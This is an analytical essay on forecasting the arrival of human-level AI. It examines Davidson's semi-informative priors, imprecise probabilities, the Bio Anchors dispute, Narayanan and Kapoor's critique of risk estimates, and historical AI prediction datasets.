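A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the approach useless, because no "first trial" of AGI ever took place and the chance of success on such a trial would not help predict later ones. Research does build on itself, and AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson accepts this and tests a model in which AGI needs several independent components. The yearly chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two components and to 6.9% with a hundred.

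The figures stay close because he holds the chance of success within the first century fixed and assumes that nobody knows how many components are left. A forecaster who knew that several were missing should give lower figures, but she would then be using evidence about AI itself, which the method deliberately excludes.

Leaving out other evidence is also the method's most serious limitation. In 2021 Davidson thought that this evidence made AGI in the next few years less likely, because the best systems were nowhere near it. Systems have since settled long-open problems in mathematics, which weakens that argument considerably. His estimate is still a usable starting point, but a forecaster in 2026 cannot adjust it as he did.

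Another worry is that the formula would give a substantial probability to anything people have failed to do, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ. Alchemists began many centuries earlier, no serious field is looking for the stone now, and it may well be impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. This answers the objection, but it also shows how heavily the result depends on the choice of inputs. Two careful people could choose values of f that differ tenfold and have no data to show which is right.

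### Declining to give a single number

Some philosophers and economists would take this disagreement as a sign that no single probability is justified. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk, such as a roulette player faces, from unmeasurable uncertainty, such as someone faces when launching a new kind of business. In the same year John Maynard Keynes denied that practical judgement could put a number on every probability, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes.

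Keynes also noticed that new evidence can leave a probability unchanged and still give it a firmer basis. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. Most people would give either coin a 50% chance of heads, though they know much more about the first. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference appears when new evidence comes in. Another head hardly changes the forecast for the first coin, but a head on the second coin's first toss raises its forecast from 50% to 67% by Laplace's rule.

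That reply doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Daniel Ellsberg gave a harder case, an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

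Imprecise probability, the modern version of this view, represents a person's belief as a set of probability distributions, like a committee whose members each hold a precise forecast that the evidence allows. Davidson thinks it would be difficult to justify an f below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. A committee covering every value in between would put the probability of arrival within the next ten years anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. Including the three ways of being ignorant about a wait of 1 to 1,000 years would raise the top of that range to 90%.

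Using a range of probabilities avoids treating any one of these starting points as neutral. However, no evidence can change the most modest-looking range, 0 to 100%. Each probability within it is updated in the usual way, but a more extreme one always moves into its place. A range from 1% to 50% can change, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move it to between 9% and 91%. But someone has to decide which extreme probabilities to exclude from the range, and that takes the same sort of judgement as choosing f.

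Ranges can also widen when evidence arrives, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin. Suppose the claim is that human-level AI will arrive by 2036, and a friend knows whether this is true. She writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then covers the markings that show which side is which. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands showing "yes", which means it landed heads if "yes" is true and tails if it is false. The chance of heads now equals the chance of arrival by 2036, so someone whose range for arrival is 0 to 100% must give heads the same range. They would have had to do so if the coin had shown "no" as well, so they knew before looking that either result would replace their exact 50% with a range of 0 to 100%.

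Defenders answer that no member of the committee has been unreasonable, since a person confident of early arrival should conclude that "yes" is probably on the heads side. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. This weakens dilation as an objection to imprecise probability in particular, though it is still odd that learning something can make a person's opinion less definite.

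A range of probabilities also makes it harder to choose what to do, because each option has many expected values and a person can't simply pick the option with the highest one. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines one common rule, maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if every member of the committee does, and may choose any option as long as no other is preferred to it. If the members disagree about whether preparing for early AI is worthwhile, the rule may permit either preparing or doing nothing.

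The philosopher Adam Elga argued that such permissiveness leads people to make bad choices. In a version of his example, a person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of each bet alone could be anywhere from −$10 to $15, depending on the coin's bias, so a person who judges them separately may refuse both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a decision rule that forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged it, but critics say the rule gives strange advice in other cases. The dispute is about how to act on a range of probabilities, and a person who is wrong about that could still be right that her evidence supports nothing more precise.

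### What it takes to get near zero

Several of these methods can produce a probability near zero, but only with a strong assumption. Spreading probability evenly over the next 10,000 years gives the coming decade 0.1%, but it also implies near-certainty that human-level AI is more than a century away. An f of 1/3,000 gives the decade 0.3%. A forecaster who uses that f must have thought in 1956 that a century of serious research had only about a 3% chance of success. She may have had reasons for such pessimism, but the failures since then cannot be among them, because they have hardly changed her view.

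Taking the pessimistic view seriously is also not enough to bring her probability for the next ten years below 1%. Suppose that in 1956 she thought a pessimistic f of 1/3,000 and an f of 1/100 were equally likely. Seventy years of failure would have raised her confidence in the pessimistic figure from 50% to about 63%. Her probability for the next ten years would still be 2.3%, and nine tenths of it would come from the f of 1/100, which she now thinks less likely. To get below 1%, she would have needed to be more than 80% sure of the pessimistic figure before the research began.

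Using a range does not make a near-zero claim easier to defend. Someone whose estimates range from 0.3% to 8% can say that arrival within ten years is less than 10% likely on this evidence, but she cannot call it negligible without ruling out the upper part of her range.

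## Whether a forecast made by an invalid method deserves any weight

Most published forecasts of human-level AI use evidence beyond the record of failure. Forecasters extend trends in computing, compare machines with brains or collect expert opinions. Critics often reply that the method is worthless, and sometimes they are right. A worthless forecast should not change anyone's estimate in either direction, but people regularly treat it as a reason to believe the opposite, or give it a little weight to seem fair.

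### When a forecast is evidence

A forecast is evidence about a date only if the method would probably have produced a different forecast had the true date been different. Imagine a cook with three kitchen scales. The first is stuck at 500 grams, the second can be off by up to 100 grams either way, and the third always reads 200 grams too heavy. All three are wrong, but she learns nothing from the first, something from the second, and quite a lot from the third once she subtracts 200 grams.

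Likelihood ratios make this exact. Suppose a reader's other evidence gives a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by a certain year. She then sees a new forecast that puts arrival either before that year ("early") or after it ("late"). The percentages in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| Method | Forecasts "late" when AI comes late | Forecasts "late" when AI comes early | Her chance of early arrival after a "late" forecast | After an "early" forecast |
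|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 90% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Crude | 70% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Leans late | 98% | 80% | 21% | 77% |

A method stuck on one answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its forecasts support neither early nor late dates. If a method leans late, a late forecast from it is weak evidence because it usually produces one, but an early forecast is strong evidence.

A method can track AI's arrival date only if it measures something that helps determine that date, such as the computing power available to researchers, because AI's future arrival cannot affect a forecast written today. A method that doesn't can still give the right year by luck. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tells a forecaster whose reasoning he considers completely broken that AI might well arrive in the predicted year anyway.

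In practice, nobody knows how often a method for forecasting human-level AI produces late dates in each case, so people usually take a weighted average of the model's forecast and the probability their other evidence suggests. If the model gives a 5% chance of human-level AI by a certain year and the other evidence suggests 25%, a weight of 0 on the model yields 25%, 0.2 yields 21%, and 0.5 yields 15%. A critic who persuades someone to cut the model's weight from 0.5 to 0 therefore raises that person's probability of early arrival by ten percentage points.

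If she knows that the model leans late, she should correct the 5% before averaging it with the 25%. She should also check that the 25% wasn't already influenced by the model. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of Open Philanthropy's biological forecast, Scott Alexander noted that the forecasting site Metaculus had the same median, 2052, but that its forecasters could have read Open Philanthropy's report.

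### Yudkowsky's case for discarding biological estimates

That report, by Ajeya Cotra and usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when somebody could afford it. Yudkowsky compares it to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive then. Supercomputers passed that speed several years early, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

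Yudkowsky thinks Moravec measured the wrong thing. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the available computing power, but he had almost no information about the other two.

Yudkowsky argues that the comparison with the brain proves little, and he uses energy as an example. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. In his view, they use computation just as differently, and comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

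An invalid calculation does not deserve weight just because its error bars are wide. Yudkowsky imagines a law by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If someone guesses that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people have 190, the law implies that the world has fifteen years left. The 200 is made up, and averaging several made-up figures doesn't help. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he writes. He would throw out the whole model so that it could not influence anyone's thinking.

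Alexander's review gives an even clearer example, in which a Victorian scientist wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist knows that the Moon travels through space, and he thinks it is about 350 kilometres wide. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is about 200 metres long, and the largest ships double in length roughly every 18 years. He concludes that spaceships will arrive in 2052, when ships will be as large as he thinks the Moon is. Alexander chose convenient numbers to get this date.

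A more cautious Victorian might let the doubling time vary from 15 to 25 years, which gives an interval from 2020 to 2127. He might also learn that the Moon is ten times as wide as he had assumed, which adds about sixty years to the original date. Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961, before any of these dates. Better measurements and wider intervals could not have improved the forecast, because reaching space does not depend on the length of ships. Nobody could have told from the calculation that the forecast would be too late.

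Yudkowsky also thought that Bio Anchors put the date too late. In his own dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate cannot be both uninformative about the date and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates his two claims. He thinks we can learn very little from the biological estimate, and he expects an earlier date because of his own view of AI, which does not depend on that estimate. Discarding Bio Anchors therefore gives no support to his early dates.

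### What the defenders claim

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report's estimate works as a soft upper limit on the wait for transformative AI, even if people end up building it another way. The report describes one very expensive route, and by the time anyone can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one.

A method doesn't have to be nearly as good to set an upper limit as to give a best guess. Someone who can walk to the next town in three hours knows she can get there in at most three hours, even if she knows little about the buses. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the amount of computation one needs is little evidence of how much the other needs. Karnofsky replied that this difference does not refute the guess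 that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did.

But the limit holds only if the walking route exists. Yudkowsky suspected that it did not, and that scaling up GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop bringing improvements not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT-3's design would probably work. This was their real disagreement, and the evidence since then favours Karnofsky. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that the scaling trends had mostly held and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared.

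The route could also take longer than the price of computing suggests because, as another commenter pointed out, suitable training data might be scarcer than computing power. Cotra had allowed for this in a passage Karnofsky quotes. She expects her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data and testing would lag behind, and to understate it by about 2075, when somebody would probably have found a different path. A reader who accepts this should lower the forecast's early probabilities and raise its later ones.

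In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report and thought that AI would almost certainly not be built in the way it assumes. He still put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had little sympathy with estimates below 10% or above 50% for 2036, but could understand anything from 25% to 75% for 2060. A crude but informative method could support limits about this loose, and the lower limit for 2036 already excludes a probability near zero.

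Karnofsky also discussed the brain's 20 watts. He would be interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had reached roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power, and had begun to master vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's, and if there were no better measure. Under these conditions the forecast would vary with the truth, and he thinks computation roughly meets them.

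The evidence that a machine with as much computing power as an animal's brain will match the animal's abilities is mixed. Yudkowsky objected that, by Moravec's reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to a spider's vision and agility. Cotra thought that a program that plays the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be impressive at.

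Chess is a better test. In a comment Alexander quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern software could have won with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have made the computation more than a thousand times cheaper, so hardware contributed more by this measure. Software contributed more by another measure, because no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. Computing power tracks progress as long as people keep finding programs that can use it.

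Defenders also value the report for making disagreements concrete. Alexander changed several inputs he distrusted, including how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, and found that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky responds to a critic who thought the report too optimistic about hardware. He says that the critic had not shown how a better assumption would change the forecast, and that a version with much more conservative assumptions still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

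Explicit inputs help people find mistakes, and readers later traced most of the error in Bio Anchors to a single input. But they don't make a method valid. The Victorian's calculation also had explicit inputs, and his critics could have argued productively for years about the doubling time of ships without fixing his method.

### How far a crude forecast should move anyone

Despite his doubts, Alexander concluded in 2022 that the report deserved an update that was not "literally zero". Two arguments persuaded him. The first was that natural designs usually outperform human ones by only a few orders of magnitude, so comparing the two is not absurd. The second was that new ideas in AI tend to appear once there is enough computing power to try them. Still, the report barely changed his mind, because its date was close to what he already believed. Four years later, in Astral Codex Ten, he recommended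 treating fallible forecasts as "small updates" that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

The less a forecaster already knows, the more a crude estimate should move her. Suppose she guesses that training human-level AI will take 10³⁰ operations, and a report with a typical error of three orders of magnitude estimates 10³⁶. The standard way to combine them is to average the exponents, weighting each by one over the square of its typical error. If her own guess is typically out by one order of magnitude, she should move only to about 10^30.6. If it is typically out by six, she should move almost to 10³⁵. A forecaster who knows very little therefore has more reason to check first whether the report's method provides any evidence.

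Many forecasts, including Cotra's, multiply a series of rough guesses. This can work surprisingly well. Someone could estimate the number of hairdressers in a city from guesses about its population, how many haircuts each person has in a year, how long a haircut takes, how many hours a hairdresser works and what share of those hours is spent cutting hair. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5). If all five errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 32. A single guess that is wrong by a factor of a million will ruin the answer however good the others are.

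The hairdresser estimate also works because the number of hairdressers can be calculated from the five quantities by simple arithmetic, whereas no such arithmetic connects the length of ships to space travel. The cost of computation can be used to date human-level AI only if computation is the main thing missing.

Cotra's guesses were also far rougher than a factor of two. Her estimates of the computation needed ran from 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, to 10⁴¹, roughly what all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Averaging several estimates reduces the error when each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. If most are estimates of something else, there is no particular reason to expect their average to be close to the answer.

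Exponential growth can make such a forecast look more reliable than it is. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error in the amount required moves the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky imagines Moravec defending his forecast in roughly this way. The defence is sound if computing power determines the date. Otherwise, it shows only that correcting the estimate of required computing power would do little to change the wrong forecast.

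Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. Four of Cotra's six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to what everybody else was forecasting. Alexander wondered whether the forecasters had all found the truth or adjusted their numbers until the answer sounded reasonable. Yudkowsky suspected adjustment, because forecasters have a habit of putting AI about thirty years away. One check is to run the method on data from earlier years, which should give earlier dates if the method merely follows this habit. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character says that the report did this and still got about 2050. That is some evidence in the report's favour, though an author who chose the inputs in 2020 could have made them fit the past.

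### Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasts and policy

A forecast can pass the likelihood-ratio test and still be too weak to justify a law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that this is true of estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates in academic work or in companies' private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a guessed number does not provide, and that it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

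Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability, beginning with reference classes. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

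A tested theory could take the place of a reference class. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids that nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. AI has no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention estimates that equate AI's computing needs with the brain's, and call the assumptions behind those estimates far more tenuous than those in the asteroid calculation.

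A good record of predicting elections does not show that a forecaster has any skill at predicting an unprecedented event, and scores hardly detect exaggeration of very unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. They calculate that under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead.

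They add that published estimates differ enormously, even after experts have spent months trying to persuade each other. They also say that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development.

This is a strong case against treating "10%" as a measurement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal supports part of it by noting that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

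In a hostile reply, the podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. The charge seems unfair, since they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only to the quality of the extinction estimates. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued that stating such probabilities lets everyone see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This answers the complaint about track records only to the extent that skill at predicting AI progress carries over to predicting extinction.

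The most damaging reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that uncertainty weakens claims on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why a good policy must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A person can hold that respectable political principle without believing that the risk is low.

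### Whether the argument carries over to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, are easier to forecast than extinction, because forecasters can build up a relevant record. So they do not extend their whole argument to dates.

The scoring problem also nearly disappears, because people disagree about whether early arrival has a 10% or a 50% chance, rather than a 1% or a one-in-a-million chance. If events happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who says 20% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 40% after about 50 independent questions. But those questions have to be about nearer events, because nobody can fully score a forecast for 2036 until then.

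The objection that there is no tested theory also applies to forecasts of dates, because comparisons with the brain are attempts to make such forecasts. Some of the trouble with reference classes applies too. Definitions are another problem. When the essay appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Forecasters can do very well on questions like that and still be poor at predicting when AI will do nearly all cognitive work.

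Their argument therefore justifies considerable distrust of any precise date. It applies equally to a government that assumes in its plans that human-level AI is at least ten years away, because that assumption is also a forecast and has no better reference class, theory or track record to support it.

### What is left after discarding a forecast

Bio Anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so a person whose other evidence points to the 2030s should expect it sooner after disregarding the report. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that the report gave people no argument for changing their minds if they expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

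Someone who discards a forecast might decline to replace it with another probability. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that policymakers who lack good evidence about catastrophic risk from AI can use other tools for handling uncertainty. But a person who declines to give a probability cannot then call early arrival unlikely.

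People who discard a forecast often replace it with just a feeling. Karnofsky says that Bio Anchors was mainly for people whose instinct is that transformative AI is nowhere close and that they can ignore it. That instinct is also a forecasting method, and it deserves weight only if people would feel it less if AI were near. Yudkowsky says that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, people were predicting that each was fifty years away, while others had expected them decades too early. If inventions feel remote about as often shortly before they arrive as they do long before, the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and deserves no more weight than the Victorian's calculation.

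## Collected predictions since the 1950s

People who feel that human-level AI is remote often say that since the 1950s, experts have promised it within a couple of decades, and it has never come. Enough old predictions survive to check whether this is true and what follows from it.

### A database and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the best-known collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, by searching the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

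Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a group. If someone gave a date only for AI weaker or stronger than human level, he used that date. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which can mean a range with its midpoint at fifteen years or a deadline at thirty.

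Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common, and seven dates lay beyond 2100. Predictions also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. This didn't surprise them, because experts tend to judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI don't get that quick feedback.

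The comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had a column headed "expert authority", whose 62 entries matched the number of supposed experts, but that column recorded how people had reached their predictions. It apparently marked predictions that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, so an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

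Armstrong then compared four groups, separating researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. The last column of the table gives the median of the dates by which people thought human-level AI was more likely than not. It comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a version of the collection cleaned by Grace's research group.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
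|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups do differ by decades, but the cleaned collection has only 13 AGI researchers, and 54% of 13 is seven people. It is also unclear whether AGI researchers expect early dates because of what they know, or chose their field because they already thought the goal was close. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate.

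### Some famous predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Computers were already doing things that had seemed to require intelligence, and several of his colleagues thought a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

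After rereading the original texts, Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as those in rough surroundings or face to face with customers. But comparative advantage is about which jobs are cheapest to leave to people, so Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do was still very strong. By 1980 it was plainly wrong.

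His optimism was not foolish at the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The workshop's organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They were as well qualified as anyone alive, and their careful proposal broke the problem into parts. A sensible reader would have trusted them over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965 with no background in computing.

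Dreyfus turned out to be right about a great deal, including how badly the programs of the day would cope with ambiguity and context. He then overreached by suggesting that digital computers might be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to tell at the time which forecaster to trust, and that nearly all of them are too sure of themselves. (Two of their five case studies, on John Searle's argument that programs understand nothing and Steve Omohundro's that advanced AI would tend to seek power, involve no dates.)

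Moravec's 2010 prediction is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky's account of it. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a personal computer to do so by 2030, and some readers think he expected AI to arrive between those dates. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts his earlier forecasts. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought it would take about twenty years, with funding like that of weapons laboratories. Neither programme happened, so neither forecast strictly failed. In *Rise of the Robots*, from 1999, he expected a robot with human intellect by 2040.

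His hardware forecasts did well, but he raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain from one trillion operations per second to 100 trillion, which moved the target further away as machines approached it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that it might never arrive if single neurons compute far more than most people thought.

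Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He derives his dates from a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolution, technology and computing all speed up along a single exponential curve. Armstrong and colleagues think the law is almost certainly wrong for evolution, since a few meteor impacts could have shifted the timing by millions of years. They find the trend in computing much more robust, because it has continued through several changes of technology.

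Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. This is a respectable record, since many of the statements were quite specific. But in assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he was judged right on 102 of 108 predictions and on 127 of 147. Someone who marks his own work so generously is not learning much from his mistakes, which is a reason to trust his trend lines more than his judgement. His 2029 forecast for human-level AI is still unresolved, and the date is now close to Kokotajlo's median.

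### Always thirty years away

Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. If forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years away, they never have to admit a mistake.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years from the collection, which left 65 predictions. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and how far away the predicted date was came to only 0.13, and the distances were similar for predictions made before and after 2000. The median distance was thirty years. This fits Platt's complaint quite well, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a long-run change would be hard to detect.

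All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than thirty years away, the median for the collection, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. Public predictors seem to have been more optimistic before 1980 than afterwards.

Individual forecasters also differ in whether they change their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, which was 24 years away. Kurzweil has kept to the same year, which is now about three years away.

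Even if forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away, this would be weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it sounds. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always give a median date thirty years away. Under the corrected version of Laplace's rule, the median gets further away over time, because the expected wait is always as long as the wait so far. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this point and concludes only that if people's answers hardly change over the decades, they are probably not using much information about what has changed.

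According to the same page, another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments is flawed. They inferred that recent predictions probably shared the old errors, because the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had about the same time horizons as the whole collection. But predictions with short horizons expire first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted human-level AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2010, half of the expired predictions would be ten-year ones, although only a third of all the predictions were. So if the expired predictions have about the same horizons as the whole collection, later predictions must differ from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

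Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict much shorter waits than younger people. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait.

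The milder claim, that people expect to live to see human-level AI, is harder to test, because a 35-year-old who predicts it in twenty-five years probably expects to be alive then, whatever her motives. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

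### Who gets into the collection

The famous optimists expected human-level AI sooner than most of their field did. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of those who answered expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had predicted.

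Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer in Michie's poll at fifty years, later than in almost all surveys of the following four decades. The form seems to have offered only about five options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article explains little about how the poll was done. Still, 63 people answered the question, while Grace counted only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the collection.

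On most definitions of human-level AI, the 59% who expected it within fifty years were wrong, and the 42% who expected it to take longer may still be right. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

People remember bold predictions better than cautious ones, and sometimes remember predictions that nobody made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald" and suggested that the robot Shakey could travel around the Moon alone for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Hardly anyone quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, who wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off.

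Muehlhauser also thinks the story of endlessly repeated promises is exaggerated. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Researchers had learned from the earlier embarrassment, and in 1984 they coined the term "AI winter" to warn against overselling.

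The predictions are not independent either. About 70% of the 65 come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky belonged to that circle, and contractors working with his institute searched for the predictions, so they probably found the people they already knew about. If five colleagues have all read the same book and all predict 2030, their agreement is closer to one opinion than five, and if they turn out to be wrong, that should count as closer to one failure than five.

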